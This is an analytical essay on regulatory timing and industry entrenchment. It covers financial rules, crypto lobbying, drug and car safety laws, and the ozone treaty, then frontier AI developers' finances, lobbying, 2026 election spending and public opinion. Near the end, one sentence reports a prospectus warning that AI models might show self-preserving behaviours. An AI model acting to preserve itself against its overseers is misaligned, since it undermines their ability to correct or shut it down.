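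Four months after that failure, regulators proposed raising the capital requirements of large banks by about 16 percent overall. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The banks ran television advertisements, threatened to sue, and argued that the rule would make loans more expensive. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered to reduce the increase to about 9 percent for the largest banks, but regulators adopted neither version. In November 2025 they loosened a separate limit on how much the largest banks can borrow. By then Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, was the Federal Reserve's head of supervision and was preparing a replacement for it.

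This sequence fits the cycle of reform and retreat that the legal scholar John Coffee describes, but fading attention can't fully explain it. The capital proposal followed some of the largest bank failures in American history and still didn't pass, possibly because the government had protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, so few voters lost money. The banks' argument also had some merit, since economists disagree about how much capital is enough, and not everyone who opposed the proposal worked for a bank.

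The derivatives rules have lasted better. According to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), leading firms held $1.6 trillion of collateral against derivatives outside clearing houses at the end of 2025. Banks have already paid for the systems that clearing and reporting require, and clearing houses earn fees from the rules, so fewer firms have a reason to seek repeal. By contrast, banks can recover the cost of extra capital as soon as the requirement falls.

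Greenspan's fear that regulation would suppress the business also looks exaggerated. BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025) puts the notional amount well above its pre-crisis level, although gross market value is below its 2008 peak.

Rules can weaken even when they are not adopted late. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks from investment banks. Like Uber, Citicorp acted before the law changed. In 1998 it agreed to merge with the insurance company Travelers, a combination the law allowed only temporarily, and Congress repealed the act's main restrictions in 1999.

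Callander asks how different finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s, rather than afterward in the Dodd-Frank Act. An earlier bureau might well have stopped some of the worst mortgages. But in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the existing bureau's staff, and Congress cut its funding cap by almost half. An agency created early would still have needed political support when the industry was at its strongest.

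### Crypto

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and customers found that billions of dollars were missing. Congress passed no law in response. Gensler, who by then chaired the SEC, used existing law. He argued that most crypto tokens were securities, like shares, and the SEC sued several large companies, including the exchange Coinbase in 2023.

Crypto companies responded by spending heavily on the 2024 elections. The political fund Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on congressional races. Fairshake was financed mostly by Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About $40 million of the spending went to defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, an industry critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The advertisements mostly dealt with subjects other than crypto, and the fund supported candidates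 from both parties. AI companies have since copied this model.

Brown lost by less than four percentage points in a state that Donald Trump won by eleven, so he might have lost anyway. The money could still have influenced politicians elsewhere, who had seen that the industry might spend against them if they opposed it. Trump had also promised to support crypto, and his family has its own crypto businesses. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, a month after he took office, so it is hard to separate the effect of the industry's spending from that of the presidential election.

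In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal crypto law. It covers stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back each token with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets and publish monthly reports on their reserves. They cannot pay interest to holders, a restriction banks wanted because they feared losing deposits. The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122.

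The industry campaigned for this law rather than simply blocking regulation. Stigler's account of firms that acquire regulation fits better, since the Act gives issuers legal status and makes customers more willing to trust them. The Act also benefits the public, because no earlier federal law required full reserves. But it states that stablecoins from approved issuers are neither securities nor commodities, which removes them from the jurisdiction of the SEC and the CFTC, much as the 2000 Act removed swaps. If the new rules prove too weak, those agencies can't use their older statutes instead.

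A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, would settle which other tokens count as securities and give the CFTC authority over much of the trading. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote after Coinbase withdrew its support, partly because of limits on the rewards companies could pay stablecoin holders. The industry could delay a bill it disliked, but it needed a new statute for permanent protection from a future SEC chair who shared Gensler's view. Passing one would take 60 votes in the Senate, and banks were lobbying against the industry over rewards.

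## Regulation that came after industries had matured

Governments often impose strict rules on industries that are already large, rich and well organised. They usually do so after a disaster, when politicians who side with the industry risk losing their seats. If this happened reliably, an industry's growth could delay rules but would seldom prevent them. Governments could then wait for better evidence at much less risk than the theory of entrenchment implies.

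### How disasters make new laws possible

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and experts in Washington to learn why some subjects reach the top of the government's agenda while others wait for years. He concluded that problems, proposals and the political mood develop more or less separately, and that a major law becomes possible when they briefly come together, a moment he called a policy window. In this theory, as Romano summarises it in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, a disaster can act as a "focusing event" that makes the public receptive to government action. People known as policy entrepreneurs then offer a solution they already favoured.

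Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. An industry therefore can't settle the matter quietly with regulators first. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events mattered more where organised groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

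Olson's theory seems to rule out such late regulation, because no single member of a large group gains enough to pay for a campaign. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a crisis gives politicians a reason to bear that cost themselves. A senator who becomes known for taking on the banks gains votes and publicity by organising people who would never have organised on their own.

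Disasters don't always lead to laws. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut. Four months later, a Senate proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?* reports that some political scientists call the 2008 financial crisis a "wasted crisis", although it led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

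### Drugs, cars and CFCs

By 1960 American drug companies sold roughly $2 billion worth of prescription medicines a year and earned about twice the average return in manufacturing. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress had required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry in December 1959. He was mainly interested in prices, but medical experts told him that many drugs were useless. He proposed to require proof of effectiveness and to make companies license their patents to competitors after three years. In June 1962 administration officials and Senate staff met privately with industry representatives and weakened the bill.

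A month later the Washington Post reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Congress then unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October. The companies' interests had not changed, but thalidomide had made it possible to pass part of what Kefauver wanted. Congress left out the patent licensing, which was a win for the companies.

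The car industry was far larger. General Motors, then the biggest industrial company in the world, had sales of more than $20 billion in 1965. Crashes killed about 47,000 Americans that year. Researchers had been studying how a car's design affects who survives a crash since the 1940s, and a House subcommittee began hearings on car safety in 1956. Manufacturers mostly blamed drivers, but in November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed the cars. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and in March 1966 its president apologised for this to a Senate subcommittee. By September the federal government had the power to set safety standards for all new cars, although the companies' interests had again not changed.

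The car companies had little experience of lobbying in Washington, because the federal government had barely regulated their products before, so this is a weaker counterexample to entrenchment than it looks. Kerr and colleagues found that a company's first lobbying campaign is the hardest to start, and the car companies were better prepared for the next dispute, over air bags. Regulators first proposed air bags or similar devices in 1969, but Congress didn't make air bags compulsory until 1991. Insurers, who paid for crash injuries, supported the requirement, and in 1983 they persuaded the Supreme Court to overturn the government's decision to drop it. Wansley (2019) includes air bags among the rules that powerful industries blocked until legislation changed the balance between interest groups, a route to late regulation that doesn't depend on a disaster. He argues that a dominant industry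 often fails to stop such legislation because it doesn't foresee how strong its rivals will become.

Companies used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when other propellants were cheap and many customers had already stopped buying the sprays. In 1980 the government proposed wider limits. Hundreds of companies that made or used CFCs formed an alliance against the plan, and the Reagan administration didn't pursue it. By the mid-1980s factories worldwide were producing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, and DuPont made roughly a quarter of that.

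British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. DuPont and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy endorsed an international limit in September 1986, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC use by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals altogether.

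DuPont had business reasons to change sides. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. It had worked on substitutes in the 1970s but shelved them because they cost more than CFCs and would sell only if its competitors had to give up CFCs too. It also feared that the United States would act alone and leave the market to foreign producers. Philip Morris also supported the 2009 tobacco law partly for competitive reasons. But the public gained far more from the ozone treaty than one would expect from Stigler's theory.

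| Rule | Industry's size | Trigger | First warning to rule | Had firms' interests changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that drugs work (1962) | About $2 billion in yearly sales | Thalidomide | 3 years from the first Senate hearings | No |
| Car safety standards (1966) | Over $20 billion in yearly sales at General Motors alone | Nader's book and the spying scandal | 10 years from the first House hearings, over 20 from early crash research | No |
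| Montreal Protocol (1987) | About a million tonnes of CFCs a year | Antarctic ozone hole | 13 years, or 4 for US aerosols | Yes, at the largest producer |

The drug and car laws are better evidence than the CFC treaty that public anger can defeat a large industry that still opposes a rule. The treaty shows that governments can also wait for opposition to weaken, but they can't count on a leading firm having a substitute to sell.

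### Why laws made in a crisis may not last

A law passed after an industry has matured can still be weakened once the crisis that prompted it is over. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a cycle in finance that he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces back to the collapse of the South Sea Company in 1720. Public anger lets legislators overcome the financial industry's opposition and pass strict laws. As attention moves elsewhere, the industry keeps lobbying, agencies weaken or delay the rules, and legislators eventually repeal parts of the laws.

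The cycle varies in length. In Coffee's account, the American banking and securities laws of the 1930s lasted largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank began to erode within a few years. He suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, whose conduct better matched the reforms. After 2008, few voters had any view on how much banks should be allowed to borrow, and people on both the left and the right wanted the easier loans that looser rules promised. Europe was slower both to tighten its rules and to loosen them. Coffee thinks the reason may be that no single party or leader dominates the European Union, so lobbyists can't succeed by winning over just one.

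The drug and car laws fit the cycle poorly. The FDA still requires proof that drugs work, and car standards are much stricter than they were in 1966. Unsafe drugs and cars keep harming identifiable people, whereas a bank with too little capital may harm nobody until the next crisis. Similarly, Coffee writes that after Bernard Madoff's enormous Ponzi scheme, nobody could conceivably have sought to repeal the regulation of mutual funds.

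### Why laws made in a crisis may be bad

Ohlrogge (2022) points out in *Financial Crises and Legislation* that some scholars use the link between crises and legislation to explain why financial laws are bad, while others use it to explain how good ones pass at all. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is the leading critic of crisis legislation. She argues that legislators in a crisis have to be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt ready-made proposals, often designed for quite different problems.

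Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at several large companies. It required independent audit committees and restricted what other services auditors could sell, but she finds little research showing that such measures improve performance or prevent audit failures. She also criticises Dodd-Frank for telling agencies to write 400 rules on an unrealistic timetable. The agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary. She suspects Congress delegated so much partly so it could blame the agencies if the rules failed.

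Romano also thinks that status quo bias makes such mistakes hard to correct, and in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* she describes the result as a one-way ratchet. Coffee expects the industry to weaken the rules over time. They disagree about how quickly one provision was cut back. It required auditors to check companies' internal controls and proved too expensive for small firms. Coffee says regulators and Congress cut it back quickly, starting with a change to the auditing standard in 2006, while Romano stresses that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. Both descriptions are accurate, because the regulators acted sooner than Congress did. How long a crisis law lasts therefore depends partly on how much of it Congress writes into the statute and how much it leaves to an agency.

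Other research questions how much financial regulation depends on crises themselves. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that many kinds of event lead to major financial laws, usually through short-lived coalitions. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* links the greater regulatory impact of crisis laws to heavier media coverage of banking and to more liberal Congresses. If the make-up of Congress matters that much, a crisis under a different majority might not make regulation possible again.

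The 1962 drug law supports part of Romano's objection. American regulators had already used the old safety law to keep thalidomide off the market, and the main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, came from hearings that weren't about thalidomide. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them more effective on average. But other economists blame much of the decline on a shortage of promising research, and few people today want companies to sell drugs without evidence that they work. Kefauver had also spent more than two years examining the industry before the crisis, and a ready-made proposal is much less worrying when legislators have studied it than when they adopt it in a hurry.

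The damage from a hasty law also depends on how easily a government can replace it. Molk and Rowell (2016), in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, treat the ability to change a policy as an option. Suppose one policy has an even chance of producing benefits of $500 million or nothing, while another is certain to produce $300 million. The first is worth only $250 million on average, but a regulator who can switch policies after a failure should still try it first, unless switching costs more than $200 million. If Romano is right that financial laws are very hard to change, the cost of switching is high and a guess made in a crisis is more dangerous.

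Molk and Rowell also show that some of a rule's effects outlast its repeal. In their example, a requirement for pollution monitors costs 9 when the government first adopts it but only 4 when the government restores it five years after repeal, partly because some of the old monitors are still there. Officials also know by then how firms behave with and without the rule. The earlier two-period calculation left out these benefits, so it somewhat undervalued early rules that an industry later gets repealed. However, a repeal that also abolishes the agency makes the rule more expensive to restore.

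### Why famous cases can't give a rate

People remember tobacco and derivatives because regulation failed, and drugs, cars and CFCs because it succeeded. Neither group can show how often governments lose the option to regulate an industry as it grows. Suppose 100 industries turned out to be harmful and governments lost the option to regulate ten of them. If historians wrote about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, someone who read all 17 histories would conclude that governments lose the option nearly half the time, rather than one time in ten.

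The case histories can still refute extreme claims and help explain how a rule passed or failed. Car safety shows that a huge industry doesn't always block a rule, and the 1965 cigarette law shows that industry pressure can sometimes take away a power to regulate. But historians rarely study industries that governments regulated early and without much of a fight, or disasters that led to no law.

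Theories of policy windows can have the same problem. A researcher who starts with a famous law and works backwards will almost always find some event that seems to explain it. Birkland's method was better in this respect because he started with the disasters and then looked at what Congress did.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviews about forty years of environmental, health and safety regulation. He concludes that the Collingridge dilemma is real and widespread but much less disabling than its starkest versions imply. He doesn't count how often governments succeeded or failed either, but his article helps explain which risks are easier to control.

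Most of the successes involved familiar dangers, even when the technology was new. Regulators can know what a new factory's smoke will do without understanding every detail of the factory. Advocates of control often fail in their first attempt or two, but Parson thinks their chances improve as an industry grows, because its total pollution becomes harder to dismiss and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Governments, for example, let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they started cleaning them up.

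This is nearly the reverse of Callander's argument that growth makes an industry harder to regulate. Both effects can operate at once, as they did when Uber grew in New York. Which effect is stronger probably varies by industry, so a closing rate λ that always rises with an industry's size would be too simple.

Governments have also managed some dangers they understood less well. Nuclear power and aviation are complicated, but they have relatively few facilities or standardised equipment, competent operators, and broad political agreement that safety matters. Engineers could therefore build in several layers of protection without calculating every risk exactly. Governments could pause some dangerous biological experiments while experts assessed them, because the research was publicly funded. Parson admits that luck, as well as good management, may explain the lack of a catastrophe in such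 cases.

The hardest cases have involved newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as the effect of CFCs on ozone, because scientists need time to agree and companies that already depend on the product have a reason to dispute the evidence. Control is also difficult when the danger depends mostly on how people use a technology, as with smartphones. Parson has similar worries about loosely defined technologies, such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, because regulators may struggle to say what a rule should cover and small technical changes may be enough to evade it. He expects such cases to become more common, so the past record may make regulation look easier than it will be.

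### When a disaster comes too late

A disaster is most likely to reopen the option to regulate if people can see the harm and agree on its cause. Thalidomide caused unusual and obvious injuries, and doctors traced them to the drug. Car crashes were just as visible, but for years most people blamed careless drivers, so tens of thousands of deaths annually did little to change car design. Nader mattered because he gave the public a different explanation, that the design of the cars was also to blame.

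Legislators also need a workable rule before public attention fades. Kefauver already had a bill, and oil-spill reformers had years of drafts. Without that preparation, a crisis may produce no law or the kind of law Romano criticises.

Even then, a late rule may not undo the harm. Parson warns that regulating late works only if the environment can tolerate the delay. The ozone treaty is a success by almost any standard, yet CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

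The two-period example shows how much the timing of the first disaster matters. Suppose again that the probability of harm is 0.4, the total damage would be 200 and a rule costs 60. The government waits and loses the option to regulate, but is certain to regain it after the first disaster. Waiting is then better than acting now only if the government regains the option before 45 percent of the damage has happened. If the disaster has only an even chance of restoring the option, that limit falls to 20 percent. Once 70 percent of the damage has happened, a rule would cost at least as much as the harm it could still prevent. Regaining the option is therefore worth nothing if the first disaster does that much of the damage, as an irreversible catastrophe would.

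## The political resources of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have gained money much faster than votes. In Callander's account, an industry's political influence depends on its money, how many voters work in it or its value chain, where those voters live, and the public's sympathy. By November 2026 the developers were very rich, but they employed few people and the public was wary of them.

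### Revenue, investment and lobbying

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the maker of the Claude models filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of investors' rights to convert their financing into shares. The operating loss was $693 million. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

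Spending on lobbying has grown much more slowly than revenue. Anthropic reported in its federal disclosures that it spent $280,000 on lobbying in 2023, $720,000 in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. That is about an 11-fold increase from 2023 to 2025, while its revenue grew more than 100-fold. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, spent $640,000 in 2024 and several million in 2025.

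The older technology companies spend far more on federal lobbying. Meta reported $19.3 million in 2023, $24.4 million in 2024 and about $26 million in 2025, and Google and Microsoft each spend roughly $10 million or more a year. Those totals cover every federal issue the companies lobby on, including tax, antitrust and privacy, so they are a poor measure of how hard the companies lobby on AI.

The newer companies' lobbying budgets are small, but they matter because starting to lobby is harder than continuing. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent not much more than the median lobbying company in Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra's data. Two years later both had established operations that they could use on any bill, so they are past the early period without lobbyists that Wansley describes.

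Frontier AI developers also have suppliers that benefit from their growth. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. Its agreements for computing power, chips and data centres total up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express. Anthropic can pay these bills only if it keeps growing quickly. Google, Amazon and Microsoft therefore have a reason to oppose rules that would slow it down, and they have been lobbying for much longer than Anthropic has.

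Investment on this scale can also shrink. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in AI shares and reports that some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. A crash would leave the industry with less to spend on politics. It could also make officials more reluctant to add to the losses of the industry's lenders.

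### Two networks of election money

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. By April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

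A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it be spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Both networks support candidates from both parties. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 specifically to oppose committees like Leading the Future.

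According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. That is less than Anthropic earned on an average day in the first half of the year, and about three-fifths of what crypto's main fund spent on congressional races in 2024. The table shows some of the larger or closer contests.

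| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary, June | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores, about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary, March | Over $1.6 million from a Public First committee for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina Senate, November | $4.8 million from two committees linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
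| Montana 1st District, November | $590,428 from Leading the Future's Republican arm for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District, November | Over $500,000 from the same Republican arm for Laurie Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District, November | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future, spent in the primaries, for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in the New York primary. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. He lost, although his side outspent its opponents by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent critic but did not gain an ally.

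These committees account for only part of the spending. Meta planned in early 2026 to spend $65 million through its own committees, mainly on state elections, which the congressional totals leave out. Rich individuals gave much more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, spent $474 million, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). These donors also care about taxes, crypto, immigration and party politics, so counting all of this as AI money would greatly exaggerate the industry's effort.

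### Why win rates mislead

By the summer, ten of the eleven candidates backed by Public First Action had won, all but Bores, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Leading the Future had also backed dozens of winners. Such records are very weak evidence of influence, because a committee can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. A committee that supports 40 incumbents, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, can expect 38 victories even if its support changes no results.

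White's *Election results* compares combined primary spending by AI and crypto committees in 88 seats with the outcomes. The committees got the result they wanted in 80 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money was spent on the winning side, because on average they spent more per seat where they lost.

The AI networks mostly avoided risk in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats, and most of the riskier candidates it backed lost.

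Even those losses are hard to interpret, because Graham, Flint and Buckhout were all Republicans and might have lost regardless of who funded them. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* lists Senate gains in five states that Donald Trump had carried by double digits in 2024. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the Republicans' defeat to the Iran war and rising costs.

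Crypto's spending may have made other legislators cautious after Senator Sherrod Brown lost in Ohio in 2024, and AI super PACs could still have had the same effect. But in 2026 Brown won the state's other Senate seat by about five percentage points, after a campaign in which he called his opponent "the face of data centers". Politicians now have a recent example of a candidate who attacked a rich technology industry and won.

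Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation in September. Leading the Future still intends to spend in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It ended the 2026 elections with just over $20 million, and its backers could easily replace what it spent.

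### Workers, customers and neighbours

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and revenue of $35 billion over the previous twelve months. General Motors, by comparison, employed over 700,000 people in 1965. Few members of Congress have many constituents who work for a frontier developer, and data centres create few permanent jobs for their cost, because most of the work is in building them.

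Customers are a more promising source of support. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year, up from just over 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had twelve months before. That growth is probably the best available sign that businesses are coming to depend on AI, although a company that spends heavily on Claude may be able to switch to another model. Anthropic also depends on a few large buyers, since five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue.

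Ordinary users are far more numerous. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025, but most of them live outside the United States and can't vote there. AI companies also haven't tested whether their American users would defend them as Uber's riders did. TikTok's users tried to defend the app in 2024, but Congress still passed the law requiring ByteDance to sell it or face a ban.

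Data centres have so far mostly created opponents for the industry, although in Callander's account the physical presence they give it in many parts of the country should help it. On 3 November voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 measures, though other trackers differ slightly, and voters chose some form of restriction in all but one. Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres, had 21 of the measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that more than three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported outright bans.

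Olson's reasoning helps explain this. People near a proposed data centre fear noise, higher electricity bills and demands on their water supply, while the benefits of the AI it runs go to users everywhere, so the neighbours have more reason to organise than the users do. Mother Jones reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. It also cites a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

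The votes have had little effect on construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Companies can usually build elsewhere. But some of the rules could be hard to undo. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on the facilities that use the most water. Only another public vote can reverse the ban.

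Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence of support for regulating how companies develop AI. Someone who voted against a data centre because of electricity prices may have no opinion on whether developers should test models for dangerous abilities. The industry could address that voter's concern by paying for its own power, without accepting any rules about its models.

### What the public thinks

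In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The question is better than most because it includes a drawback of regulation, but slower development is vague, and few people would expect to notice it in their own lives.

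In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58 percent were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent were more concerned that it would go too far. About 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, so people who distrust the companies won't necessarily trust a particular bill.

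More recent polls mostly concern data centres, and their results depend on the question asked. An Ohio Northern University poll, reported in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), found that 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed building data centres in their own communities. A Bowling Green State University poll from October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, perhaps because people who want time to think can support a pause without opposing them for good.

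An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This widely reported result combines two subjects, and voters who wanted more data centres could also have given that answer. It is better evidence that people had heard about AI than of what they wanted done about it. That awareness still makes AI regulation less like the technical questions on which Olson expected small groups to win easily.

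### How the industry compares with earlier ones

The earlier industries were at different ages when regulators first tried to restrict them, so the comparison is only rough.

| Industry | Main political strength | Public attitude | United against regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1964 | Growers in several states, tax revenue, more than 40 percent of adults smoking | A ban unpopular, warnings less so | Largely |
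| Derivatives, 1998 | A few large dealers, and senior officials who agreed with them | Few people knew about the issue | Largely |
| Ride-hailing, 2015 | Riders and drivers in every large city | The service was popular | Yes, but taxi companies wanted regulation |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Revenue, investors, large business customers, and governments that want AI | Wary, with organised local opposition | No |

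Frontier AI is closest to derivatives in how few firms are involved and how technical the rules would be. But AI companies face a great deal of public opposition, while derivatives dealers faced almost none in 1998. AI companies also have far fewer workers and suppliers across the country than tobacco companies had, and their users like them less than Uber's users liked Uber. Money therefore makes up a larger share of their political strength, and Barnett rates company influence as easier to reverse than dependence.

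Unlike tobacco companies, which denied for decades that nicotine was addictive, AI developers say openly that their products could be dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its models might show "self-preserving behaviors", according to CNA. The company's chief executive has also called for slower development of advanced models. Regulators can quote these statements when they argue that the risk is real.

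Callander had hoped that AI companies would oppose each other in politics, and they now do so over state laws and safeguards. This division may not last. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a modest safety bill. Anthropic's share structure offers some protection against a similar reversal. Its founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors can't easily force them to change position, but this also makes the company's support for regulation depend on a handful of people.

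The founders also face commercial pressure. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. A company in that position has good reason to support rules that bind everyone, and just as much reason to oppose rules that bind it more tightly than its competitors.

### Governments that want AI for themselves

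Much of the industry's protection from regulation comes from governments that want powerful AI for economic growth and national security. Companies do not need to lobby officials who already believe that a rival country will gain a military advantage if domestic developers slow down. Greenspan's opposition to derivatives rules likewise seems to have come from sincere belief.

In the United States, this attitude has survived a change of party. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech calling for investment to keep the country ahead of China. The AI Now Institute reads the speech as making the government an enabler of frontier developers. Biden's administration also began to present a public research programme as a way to compete with other countries, though the programme was originally meant to counter the concentration of AI resources in a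 few companies. President Trump went further and treated regulation itself as a way to lose the race.

European governments moved in the same direction. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI, and President Macron promoted France's nuclear power to attract data centres. The institute campaigns against the industry's power, and its account ends in spring 2025, but these decisions are on the public record.

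A government that prefers not to regulate AI still has the option, but it can lose that option if its armed forces and agencies come to rely on AI, because restrictions would then hurt the state as well as the companies. For example, Barnett writes that governments may hold large numbers of AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to admit foreign inspectors, which would make an international limit on training very hard to verify. Governments might also stockpile chips if they expected such a limit.

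Security can equally be a reason to control AI. Governments regulate nuclear power strictly, partly because they take its dangers seriously, and an official who thinks AI could decide a war has reason to worry that others might steal or misuse it. Buying AI also gives governments some leverage, since they can write safety conditions into their contracts without passing a law.

Voters seem to care less about the race with China than their leaders do. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues after the midterms that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where her party needed it to.

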